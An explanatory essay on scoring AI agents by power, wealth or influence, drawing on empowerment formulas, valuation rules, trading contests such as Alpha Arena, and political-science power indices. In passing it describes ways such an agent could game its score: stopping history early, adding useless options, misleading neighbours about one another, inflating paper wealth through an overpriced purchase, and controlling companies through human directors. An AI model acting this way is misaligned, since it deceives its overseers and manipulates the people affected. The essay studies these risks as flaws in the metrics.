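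The formula for time has the same feature. One period at 2 bits scores 2, and adding an equally good second period lowers the score to 1. If history can stop early in the AI's model, the AI may therefore prefer to stop it. Developers could prevent this by still counting the periods after the stop, as Heitzig and Potham do in their example with the destroy button.

### Options nobody wants, and people who want differently

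Since every goal counts equally, the AI can raise its score by adding options nobody would use. Suppose a sick person can attain three ordinary goals for certain and has a 50% chance of a cure. With ζ at 2, the person's power is log<sub>2</sub>(3 + 0.25), or 1.70 bits. Making the cure certain raises it to 2 bits, but adding two new flavours of ice cream to the original options raises it to 2.39.

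Few people would prefer the extra flavours to the cure. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight. That would probably favour the cure, but the AI would then have to estimate what people want, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

A commenter on Cannell's essay raised the related objection that an AI trying to empower people would want them to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepted that power is a good guide only to long-term interests, and proposed using learned human values for the short term. The commenter also imagined an AI brainwashing someone to be more power-hungry so that they would gather more resources afterwards. Cannell expected that a capable AI could more easily do the work itself, and thought any changes it did make to people's minds would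 probably be in their long-term interest. But Cannell also found it plausible that such an AI would want people to upload their minds to computers and reduce the biological population, which many people would not regard as help.

Heitzig and Potham's formula partly avoids the brainwashing problem. It adds up all the goals a person might have, so the AI can't directly raise its score by changing the goals they do have, but it can still do so by changing how they pursue goals. In the example with 19 options, making the person more consistently rational could raise their chance of getting what they choose from 53% to 89%, and their power from 2.4 to 3.9 bits. Good teaching might achieve that, but so might making them less easily distracted by their friends.

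The AI might also mislead people about one another. If neighbours would repair a shared road only when each expected the others to help, the AI could gain by telling everyone that the rest had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham list such manipulation as a likely behaviour and suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about each other differ from its predictions.

Scoring people's power doesn't limit the machine's own power. An AI that does research to help people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether that is a problem as long as people's power is also growing.

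## Whether wealth can be measured and ranked without rules set by people

Banks and land registries already keep records of wealth, but people made the rules behind those records, and anyone who wants to rank agents by wealth needs further rules about what things are worth, when to count them and how much risk to allow. Wealth still looks much easier to score than power, because an AI that scored people's power would have to work out what they could do if they wanted something else.

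### What makes money money

According to the philosopher John Searle in *Social Ontology* (2006), a twenty-dollar bill is money only because people accept it as money, much as a certain position on a chessboard is checkmate only because chess players count it as one. Searle writes such rules as "X counts as Y in context C" and calls the facts they create institutional facts. A knife's ability to cut is not a fact of this kind, because it depends on the knife's shape and not on what anyone thinks of it.

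Searle describes a village wall that at first keeps strangers out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but people still treat the line as a boundary. The edge of a building plot is usually like that line of stones, a boundary because people treat it as one and not because it is hard to cross. A surveyor could test the soil and measure the slope without learning who owns the plot.

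People can still be wrong about institutional facts, for example by mistaking a $20 bill for a $50 bill. Searle calls a statement epistemically objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to it. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is not. A thing is ontologically objective if it would exist even if nobody had any thoughts or feelings about it, as a mountain would. Wealth, such as a bank balance, can therefore be objective in the ordinary, epistemic sense, but not in the stronger, ontological one.

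Searle adds that money doesn't need notes or coins. A list of numbers is enough, as long as a purchase lowers the buyer's number and raises the seller's. Similarly, a blindfold chess player can have a queen without a physical piece. Having the queen means being allowed to make certain moves, just as having $1,000 means being allowed to buy certain things. This weakens the argument that people compare fortunes without a rulebook, because the comparison relies on detailed rules about who owns what, even though nobody has a complete list of the ways to get rich.

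Property rules have gaps. In many poorer countries, families have no title deed to land that everyone nearby accepts is theirs. Searle, drawing on the economist Hernando de Soto, points out that the authorities can't tax these families as owners and that banks won't lend against the land. Whether such a family is recorded as owning land would depend on whether the person counting included only registered property or asked the neighbours.

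Sometimes two sets of rules conflict. In an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith objects that contested property has no single "context C" to settle who owns it. Searle answers that some of these problems call for legal or political solutions, not a better philosophical analysis. That is fair, but it doesn't help an accountant who has to close the accounts before the court rules. The accountant could value a 60% chance of winning a $1 million field at $600,000, but that figure depends on a forecast of what judges will do.

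### Whose money an AI agent has

An AI agent with a debit card spends money that legally belongs to the person or company holding the account. Some American legislators want to keep it that way. A bill in Ohio would declare that AI systems are not persons and bar them from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth, though the Regulatory Review listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026.

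If net worth means what an agent legally owns, all AI systems that cannot own property tie at zero. A useful score would have to count what an agent controls, and somebody would have to define control. Suppose one agent manages a $10 billion pension fund and earns it an extra $5 million, while another turns $100 into $10,000. The pension agent manages more money and made the larger gain, but the other agent multiplied its stake by 100. The pension fund's trustees could also dismiss their agent tomorrow, which may mean that it never controlled the money.

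Cryptocurrency probably comes closest to money that an AI could hold by itself. The software lets anyone with the right secret key spend the coins, without checking who or what is using it. If only the AI knew the key, nobody else could spend the coins, whatever a court ruled about who owned them. But people choose to run that software, and the coins would buy nothing if nobody accepted them.

An AI could also control wealth through a company. Searle notes that a corporation needs an address and a list of officers, but no physical object is the corporation. A company can therefore own ships and houses while its human director does whatever an AI suggests. A law against AI directors might not stop this, and a score based on legal ownership would not count the company's assets as the AI's.

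### Ten houses and one ship

Possession depends less on law than ownership does. An observer could count the houses an agent occupies and the ships it steers without checking ownership records, but would still have to decide what counts as a house, such as whether to include a shed.

Suppose agent A has 10 houses and 1 ship, and agent B has 1 house and 10 ships. We can't tell who is richer just by counting houses and ships. If a house costs $300,000 and a ship costs $500,000, A's property is worth $3.5 million and B's is worth $5.3 million. If the price of a ship then falls to $100,000 and both agents keep what they own, A's property is worth $3.1 million and B's is worth $1.3 million, so A is now richer.

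The difference between A's and B's wealth is nine times the price of a house minus nine times the price of a ship, so their ranking depends only on which costs more. Without prices, an observer can rank one agent above another only if it has at least as much of everything and more of something. For example, an agent with 10 houses and 10 ships is ahead of both A and B, as long as having more is never a burden. Tarsney found that measures of power have a similar limit.

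The observer could combine houses and ships into one total without relying on anyone's agreement, for example by weighing them. That total would be objective in the stronger sense, but it would rank a heap of gravel above a gold watch, and nobody would have a reason to care about it. Prices are useful because they reflect what people want, although, as with Posner's night flights, they also reflect how much money people have.

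### What one more flat can do

An appraiser can value a flat from recent sales of similar ones, a personal inspection, or a model that predicts the price from features such as size and location. An owner can sometimes set sale prices, although they look like the firmest evidence because somebody paid them.

An investor owns 99 identical flats. The most recent sale of such a flat was for $300,000, so at that price the 99 are worth $29.7 million. The investor now buys another for $330,000. If the new price applies to all of them, the 100 flats are worth $33 million. After subtracting the $330,000 spent, the investor is $2.97 million richer on paper, because overpaying by $30,000 raised the value of each of the other 99 flats by $30,000.

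The investor might not be able to turn that gain into cash. If a buyer would pay only $270,000 per flat to take all 100, the investor would get $27 million, $6 million less than the flats' paper value. US and international accounting rules do not always correct for this. For shares with a quoted price, they require companies to multiply the price by the number of shares held, even if selling them all would push the price down.

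A different valuation rule can reduce or remove the paper gain. The table assumes the nine sales before the investor's purchase were all at $300,000.

| Rule for valuing each flat | Paper result of buying one flat for $330,000 |
|---|---|
| Last sale price | +$2,970,000 |
| Average of the last ten sales | +$270,000 |
| Median of the last ten sales | −$30,000 |
| What the owner paid for it | $0 |

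One inflated purchase barely affects the median, or middle value. But if the investor buys six flats in a row for $330,000 each, the median rises to $330,000 and the $2.97 million gain returns. Valuing flats at their purchase price is harder to exploit, but it can give identical flats very different values. An investor who bought 99 flats long ago for $100,000 each would show $9.9 million, while someone who bought 99 identical flats last year for $300,000 each would show $29.7 million.

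A person with 99 flats may have good reasons not to try this, such as a bank that might become suspicious, but an AI agent trained to increase its net worth would have a direct reason to try it.

### Zillow's houses

Models can estimate the value of a house that nobody has sold for years, but a model accurate enough to inform people may not be accurate enough to trade on. Zillow, an American property website, was known for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it began buying houses to renovate lightly and resell, using algorithms to help predict the resale prices.

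On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million and warned of a further loss of $240 million to $265 million. It said it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far less predictable than expected. Zillow had also bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter while selling only 3,032, and it didn't have enough workers to renovate them all, so it was holding many houses when its forecasts fell.

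Zillow may also have had a problem that would affect any buyer in its position. Suppose a model overestimates half of all houses by $20,000 and underestimates the other half by $20,000. Owners who know what their houses are worth will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The company then overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys, even though its model's average error is zero. Owners have no such choice to make when the company only publishes its estimates on a website. An AI agent scored by such a model could likewise collect houses that the model overvalued.

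### The richest thousandth

Economists disagree about valuation even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. The US government taxes income every year but not total wealth, so there is no official list of fortunes. In 2016, the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated Americans' wealth by working backwards from the income on tax returns. They concluded that the richest 0.1% of American families held 7% of the country's household wealth in 1978 and 22% in 2012.

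To estimate wealth from income, Saez and Zucman had to assume a rate of return. If someone reports $40,000 in interest and savings earn 1% a year, that person has $4 million in savings. At 4%, it takes only $1 million to earn the same interest. For each broad type of asset, they originally applied the same rate to everyone. The economists Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick later found that rich people earn higher interest rates than ordinary savers, partly because they hold more corporate bonds and fewer bank deposits. Applying one rate to everyone therefore overestimates how much the rich have in interest-paying assets.

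Smith, Zidar and Zwick estimated that the richest 0.1% held about 15% of household wealth, compared with more than 20% under the equal-rate method. Their correction also halved the growth in top wealth shares since 1980. Saez and Zucman accepted that the rich earn somewhat higher rates, but disputed how large the correction should be. A gap of five percentage points, which can result from an assumption about interest, amounts to more than $4 trillion. Researchers also disagree about the value of private companies, which have no share price.

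Both sides still agree that wealth in America is very concentrated. The choice of method matters more when a comparison is close, such as between two AI agents that each own a private company.

### A bet that is good on average

Even an exact measure of wealth doesn't determine which risks an agent should take. Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered a bet on a fair coin that multiplies its money by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the bet adds 5% per round on average. An agent that wants the highest average wealth should accept it every time.

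After 100 rounds, agents that start with $100 will have an average of $100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $13,150. But the median agent gets 50 heads and 50 tails. Each pair of a head and a tail multiplies its money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so it ends with $100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 52 cents.

In *Ergodicity economics a primer*, Collins simulated 10,000 people taking this bet. After 100 rounds, 86% of them had less than they started with, while the richest person had $117 million, or 70% of all the money. The average had grown, mostly because of that person.

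An agent can do better by betting less. The table shows what happens to $100 depending on how much of its money the agent bets on the coin in each round. The last row assumes that the agent can borrow for free.

| Amount exposed each round | Average after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $100 |
| A quarter of its money | $346 | $186 |
| All of its money | $13,150 | $0.52 |
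| Two and a half times its money | About $13 million | $0 |

In the last row, the agent loses everything unless all 100 flips land heads. The chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰, but the prize is so large that the average is still the highest in the table. The instruction "maximise wealth" doesn't specify which column to use. Betting a quarter, the choice given by the Kelly criterion, makes money grow fastest in the long run.

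The physicist Ole Peters has argued that economists are wrong to judge such bets by averaging over all possible outcomes, because nobody lives through all of them. Someone who keeps taking the bet will lose about 5% of their money a round. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that when gains and losses multiply, swings reduce long-run growth even if they leave the average unchanged. In an experiment described in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), people were more cautious when bets multiplied their wealth than when bets added or subtracted fixed amounts.

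Many economists are unconvinced that they made a mistake. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, defend the standard theory, in which people judge an outcome by how much they value it, not by its dollar amount. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out that this theory can explain why someone would refuse the coin toss. Someone who values each doubling of wealth equally values money by its logarithm. For them, the bet averages (ln 150 + ln 60)/2, or 4.55, which is less than the 4.61 (ln 100) they get from keeping $100. The dispute matters little for scoring an AI, because neither side would tell the agent only to get as rich as possible. Peters would replace average wealth with long-run growth, and the economists would replace it with a stated attitude to risk.

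Someone must also choose the date on which to compare the agents' wealth, because it can change the ranking. After one round, an agent that bets everything has a 50% chance of being ahead of one that refuses to bet. After two rounds the chance is 25%, and after 100 it is about 14%. A developer who stops early will often rank the betting agent first. The date can also change behaviour, since an agent running a simulated shop has less reason to restock when it knows the run is about to end.

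### How long skill takes to show

Luck is a problem when developers treat wealth as evidence of ability, as Suleyman's test does, but not when the score is meant to measure only wealth, because a lottery winner really is rich.

Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio. This is the average return above what cash would have earned, divided by the volatility, which is how much the return typically varies from year to year. For example, a fund that beats cash by 10% a year on average, with a volatility of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

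To check whether that average could be luck, a statistician divides it by its standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be from the truth. The result is the t-statistic. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years *T*, so if the years are independent,

*t* = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Researchers usually want a *t*-statistic of at least 2. An investor with no skill would get a result that far from zero, in either direction, about one time in 20. An investor with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach 2, because 0.5 × √16 = 2, and an AI model may be changed or replaced in that time. Over 17 days, the same investor still has a 46% chance of doing worse than cash.

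Ability is especially hard to measure from trading results, because other traders compete away easy profits and prices swing for reasons unrelated to any one trader. A bakery with regular customers has much steadier revenue. If its Sharpe ratio were 4, three months would be enough for a *t* of 2. Earnings may therefore reveal ability much faster in an ordinary business than in the stock market, though a bakery will have fewer chances to make a million dollars.

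### Alpha Arena

In October 2025, the AI company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and told them to make as much profit as possible trading cryptocurrencies. This was the first season of a contest called Alpha Arena. The models received the same prices and instructions but no news. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling, with up to 20 times as much money as they put down. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language article, gives the results after 17 days:

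| Model | Return | 
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Ownership and valuation were not in dispute here, because Nof1 supplied the money and the exchange had current prices for every contract. But the table still isn't a good ranking of ability. To reach a *t*-statistic of 2 in 17 days, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9, far above what almost any fund achieves.

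Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trade that shows how quickly the balances could move. Claude had about $10,260 in its account and bought $67,000 of Bitcoin. The price rose by 2.75% in less than 16 hours, and Claude made roughly $1,840 before fees, or 18% of its account. It had planned to sell if the price fell by about 1.5%, which would have cost it roughly $1,000. Claude was ahead after that trade, but it finished the contest down 31%.

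The closing date also mattered. Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. A week later, most of those gains were gone. If Nof1 had ended the contest on 27 October, both models would have looked like highly skilled traders.

Nof1 warned in advance that early success might be luck, that one short season had little statistical power, and that the rankings had varied between trial runs. Small changes to the instructions also affected how the models traded. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated the results, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. The final balances therefore depended partly on how well Nof1's instructions suited each model.

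The next contests, in November and December 2025, used digital tokens that tracked American technology stocks. Eight models competed under four sets of rules, including one that forced them to trade defensively and one that let them see how their rivals were doing. Each model started with $10,000 under each set of rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that together the models lost about a third of the money, and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable.

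ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes an announcement by Nof1's founder that Grok 4.20 made money in all four versions and gained 12% on average. That is better evidence of skill than one win. If each result independently had the same 6-in-32 chance of being profitable, one of the eight models would profit in all four versions only about 1% of the time. But the four versions ran over the same two weeks with the same stocks, so one lucky view of the market could have produced all four profits. An earlier Grok model had lost 45% in the cryptocurrency contest.

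### More runs and better comparisons

Running each model many times would help separate skill from luck, but a live market period like November can't be repeated. Researchers can replay old prices instead, if they are careful about what the model already knows. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked it how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, so some of what looked like forecasting in a replay of 2022 might have been memory.

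Small mistakes in the replay can also make a losing trading rule look profitable. Wang tested a simple rule that bought stocks after good news about a company's earnings or outlook and bet against them after bad news. When the replay matched news to prices by date, the rule made 0.32% per trade. But some of that news came out after the market had closed, so the rule was trading on it before it was published. When the rule could react only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

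Wang ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times in total on three periods of US stock prices, some with company names and dates hidden. Two runs that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run could easily have put them in the wrong order.

The ranking also changed with the market. In the runs with hidden names, Claude Haiku 5.5 came first in 2022, when stocks fell, and fifth out of six in both 2020 and 2026, when they rose. It had mostly kept its money out of the market. Each of those results came from one run, but any investor who avoids risk will tend to rank higher when the market falls than when it rises.

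Wang therefore tried to separate what an agent earned by choosing good stocks from what it earned through general movements, such as a rise in the whole market or in fast-growing companies. Alpha is the part of the return that these movements don't explain. None of the 91 runs had an alpha that Wang could distinguish from luck. With a year of data, an agent's alpha would have had to be about 14% to be distinguishable from luck, so modest skill could have gone unnoticed. But the average alpha across the runs was −2.3% a year, which gives little reason to think the agents had such skill.

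Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* discusses a Chinese study that found an even larger gap between wealth and skill. Qwen 3.6 Plus made 85.3%, while the market index made 36.9%. But after the researchers removed the effects of general market movements and investment styles, Qwen's alpha was negative. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive alpha, and it was just 0.2%. Alpha depends on which effects researchers choose to remove, so it requires even more human choices than a bank balance does.

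Tests of stronger models have not settled the matter. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) had nine frontier models design strategies using Chinese stock data from 2022 and 2023, then tested the strategies on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra came first, but no model beat a portfolio that held every stock in equal amounts. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) compared frontier models on 416 situations from live trading and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of their decisions.

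There may be better trading agents that the public doesn't know about. ThinkAdvisor quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, who expects the owners of a successful one to keep quiet about it. A public ranking by wealth would then leave out the most successful agents.

### When agreed rules are enough

People who want to score AI systems by money can accept that wealth depends on rules and reply that many useful measures do too. People agreed on the length of a metre, and carpenters can still use it to find out whether a shelf will fit. Banks, tax offices and divorce courts value property every day, usually without settling any philosophical questions. Unlike the length of a shelf, a fortune exists only because people recognise it, so the comparison with a metre is imperfect. But a developer comparing two agents mainly needs everyone to apply the same procedure.

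Such a procedure could be fairly simple. The developer could give each agent $100,000 and a year, subtract the cost of running it, and make it sell everything before the accounts close. Counting only cash would settle how to value the investor's flats, because a paper gain would count only if somebody paid for it. But the rule would penalize an agent that had spent the year building a good business and had to sell it in a hurry. To reduce this problem, the developer could allow more time or invite several independent buyers to bid for the whole business.

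The developer would also have to specify how to combine the results of repeated trials. Ranking agents by their median would discourage the worst gambles in the coin-toss example, while ranking them by their average could reward an agent that usually went bankrupt. Twenty independent trials would cut the effect of luck on the average by a factor of about 4.5. Trials in the same market would help less, because the same boom or crash would affect all of them.

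For many purposes the rules don't have to be precise. If one agent reliably turns $100,000 into $1 million and another reliably loses half, no reasonable choice of interest rate or closing date is likely to reverse their ranking. Rules matter more when the results are close, when much of the wealth is hard to sell, or when the agent can influence the valuation.

An agent trained to increase its wealth may find weaknesses the developer missed in the valuation rules. Independent auditors could look for these weaknesses, as they do in company accounts, although companies usually choose and pay their own auditors.

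## Whether influence over people and events can be counted

A developer who scored AI agents by their influence would first need something to count. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Will AGI Emerge Through Self-Generated Reward Loops*, describes one possible score for power, which would combine the number of systems, people and decision-making processes that an AI directly or indirectly controls. Access to a company's servers, media influence and habits the AI had reliably shaped in people would all count. The score would fall when somebody revoked one of the AI's permissions or overruled it. The post raises the question of whether future systems might train themselves on scores like this, and notes that they could drift away from what people intended.

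Permissions are easy to count because the servers keep a list of them, but influence over people is harder to count. Suppose the AI advises a manager who has 40 employees and usually takes its advice. The AI might control nobody, one person or 41, depending on what counts as "indirect" control. If the company's accountant gives the same advice, the AI and the accountant could both be credited with all 41. The penalty for being overruled doesn't help much, because an AI that recommended only what the manager already wanted would never be overruled but would have no influence.

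### The difference an action makes

The political scientist Robert Dahl tried to separate influence from coincidence in 1957. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, imagines standing on a street corner and commanding the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left at a junction where it normally goes straight on really does have power over the drivers. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B otherwise wouldn't do. The amount is

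*M* = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that B does it if A acts, and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the probability if A doesn't.

Suppose an AI assistant writes to a town councillor in favour of a cycle lane. If the chance of a yes vote is 0.8 with the letter and 0.3 without it, the assistant's power, *M*, is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. Counting successes would give the assistant 0.8, which includes yes votes the councillor would have cast without the letter. *M* can also be negative. Dahl's example is a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

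The 0.3 is hard to measure because a councillor either gets the letter or doesn't, and nobody can observe both results. With enough councillors, a researcher could send the letter to a random half and use the other half to estimate what would have happened without it. If 80 out of 100 vote yes with the letter and 30 out of 100 without it, the 95% confidence interval for *M* is about 0.38 to 0.62. If the groups are smaller, with 8 out of 10 and 3 out of 10 voting yes, the interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.88. For a single decision, such as whether a country goes to war, there are no groups to compare.

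Dahl and two colleagues ran into this problem when they ranked 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and taxes between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know what the Senate did when a senator stayed out of an issue, but the records showed only how senators voted. So they compared how often a bill passed when a senator voted for it with how often it passed when the senator voted against it. A senator who took no position beforehand, guessed which side would win and voted with it would get the highest possible score. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon and pointed out that the Senate has power over such a senator. To detect chameleons, researchers would need records of what senators did before each vote, and Dahl doubted that many such records existed for any institution. AI systems may be easier to study, since their logs can show whether they lobbied anyone before a decision,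 though not what people would have done otherwise.

*M* also depends on which actions the researcher considers. In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so *M* is 0. Threatening to fail Jones raises it to 99 in 100, so *M* is 0.98. A developer would therefore have to state which actions count. If blackmail counts because the agent could attempt it, it can raise the score of an agent that would never attempt it, much as empowerment counts options an agent never uses.

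It is also hard to compare influence over different people. Dahl could get ten students to give up a trip to New York and come to an exam on a Friday afternoon with near certainty. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. If 60 students parked there, the police changed the behaviour of 30 people and Dahl changed that of ten, but comparing those numbers treats moving a car as equal to giving up the trip. Dahl thought there was no valid way to combine the number of people, the kinds of behaviour and the change in probability into one scale. A researcher has to decide what is comparable for a particular purpose. Few people, for example, would treat persuading 49 undergraduates to support a bill as equal to persuading 49 senators.

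### Questions that never come to a vote

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied who had influence in New Haven by looking at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Different people were influential in each area, which suggested that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected that researchers like Dahl had noticed only one of power's two forms. People can also use power to keep a proposal from being considered at all, and a study of who wins votes will miss them.

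Air pollution in Gary, Indiana, is a well-known example. Gary, a steel town, acted against pollution in 1962, thirteen years after its neighbour East Chicago. Comparing the two, the political scientist Matthew Crenson argued that the steel company's reputation for power had kept the issue off Gary's agenda, without the company having to win a vote or even make a threat. But the delay doesn't prove that the company had this power. Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that steelworkers may have had to weigh clean air against their jobs, and he criticises a prominent account of the case for assuming there was no such trade-off.

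Baldwin also argues that the objection doesn't refute Dahl's definition. Bachrach and Baratz were criticising one of six working measures in *Who Governs?*, and never cited the 1957 article. The formula can cover agendas if *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the chances that an issue stays off the agenda. Debnam (1975) similarly argued in *Nondecisions and Power* that studying decisions could do everything the concept of nondecisions required. Debnam added that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish issues that somebody secretly suppressed from issues that a community's habits left out.

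The formula can cover agendas in principle, but somebody has to know which missing issues to look for. Suppose an AI assistant prepares the agendas for a company's board meetings. The company could assign a random half of them to a human secretary and compare the topics. If executive pay normally came up at every second meeting, its absence from the assistant's agendas would soon be obvious. But a topic that normally came up once in 50 meetings would have a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 meetings even if nobody was suppressing it.

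### Votes and voting power

Formal committees are easier to study because their rules fix who can vote and how many votes are needed to pass a measure. Even there, members' influence isn't proportional to the votes they hold. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed a way to calculate each member's share of power from the rules alone. In their method, members join the yes side one at a time, and the member whose votes bring the total up to the required number, called the quota, is pivotal. A member's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

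In *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, Brodie (2011) uses what he calls a famous example, in which A has 50 votes, B has 49, C has 1, and the quota is 51.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

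A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so A has 2/3 of the power and B and C have 1/6 each. B's 49 votes give B no more power than C's single vote gives C, because A can win with either of them and neither can win without A.

Other indices also give B and C equal power, but the amount varies by index. The Banzhaf index counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left. There are three such groups for A and one each for B and C, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, uses a slightly different count and gets 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7.

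These calculations avoid Dahl's problem with *p*<sub>2</sub> by assuming how the others vote. Suppose A and B each decide by tossing a fair coin. If C votes yes, a proposal passes whenever A votes yes, which is half the time. If C votes no, it passes only when both A and B vote yes, which is a quarter of the time. C therefore changes the chance of passing by 0.25. If A and B always vote alike, the figure falls to 0, because C's vote never matters. If they always vote against each other, it rises to 0.5. The rules and the number of votes each member holds are the same in all three cases, so measuring C's actual influence requires knowing how A's and B's votes are related.

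Riker also compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four distinct meanings, so measures of power may not measure the same thing. If three people have equal votes and no sway over one another, Shapley and Shubik's index, which measures control over results, gives each of them 1/3 of the power. Dahl's measure gives each of them zero because it measures control over other people. An AI with a casting vote on a committee and an AI that persuades the committee's members would do well on different measures.

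It is rare to find independent evidence of who really has power, but company shareholders offer some. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), used shareholdings from 444 large British companies. Case studies and expert opinion suggested that a holding of 20% to 30% is often enough to control a company, provided that the other holdings are small. Two of the companies show how much the other holdings matter:

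| Company | Largest holding | Second-largest holding | Shapley-Shubik power of largest | Banzhaf power of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | At least 0.98 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.23 |

The Banzhaf index fits the experts' view much better, and Leech concluded that Shapley and Shubik's index was unsuitable for shareholders. If Liberty's second shareholder sold its shares to thousands of small investors, the largest shareholder could gain control without buying any shares. The Banzhaf index would reflect that change, but a score based on holdings would not. The Banzhaf index still leaves out much of what happens before a vote. Leech notes that many fund managers avoided voting and put pressure on companies behind the scenes, and that power used to set the agenda may not be observable.

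### The resources of nations

States rarely settle disputes by voting, so researchers usually rank their power by counting resources. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project, averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with shares of 20%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 5% and 14% would score 12%.

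The index gives steel production the same weight as military spending, and it favors large countries. For 2007 it gave China about 20% of the world's capability and the United States about 14%, although the United States spent far more on its armed forces. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), argues that such measures count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A large population can produce a lot and fill a large army, but it also needs food, policing and protection, which use up resources the country might otherwise use abroad.

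Beckley's simple substitute is GDP multiplied by GDP per head. Suppose one country has a billion people who produce $2,000 each, and another has 50 million people who produce $40,000 each. Both have a GDP of $2 trillion, but the richer country scores 20 times as high on Beckley's measure because its GDP per head is 20 times as high.

Beckley tested the measures against the results of past disputes and wars and found that the new one predicted the winner more often than CINC did. The political scientists Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel reported in 2019 that the usual ratio of two countries' CINC scores predicted how military disputes ended barely better than guessing. Machine-learning models they trained on the same underlying data predicted the results about ten times as well. Much of the index's weakness therefore came from how it combined the data.

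Predicting disputes better does not provide a general measure of national power. Most military disputes end without a clear winner, and a government that expects to lose may concede before one starts. The stronger side's greatest successes could therefore be missing from the data, for much the same reason that Gary's pollution was missing from the council's agenda. Dahl called resources the base of power and said they are inert until somebody uses them. Counting an AI agent's money, computers and passwords would likewise measure only the base of its power.

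### Followers and effects

Follower counts look more promising, since followers have chosen to listen. In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (2010), Meeyoung Cha and colleagues compared Twitter users' follower counts with how often others repeated their posts or mentioned their names. The users with the most followers didn't necessarily have the posts that spread furthest. Eytan Bakshy and colleagues tracked links posted by 1.6 million Twitter users in 2009. The links that spread most tended to come from people with many followers whose earlier links had also spread widely, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict which person or link would succeed. Follower counts may therefore be useful to an advertiser who pays a thousand people to post something, but of little use in predicting how far any one person's post will spread.

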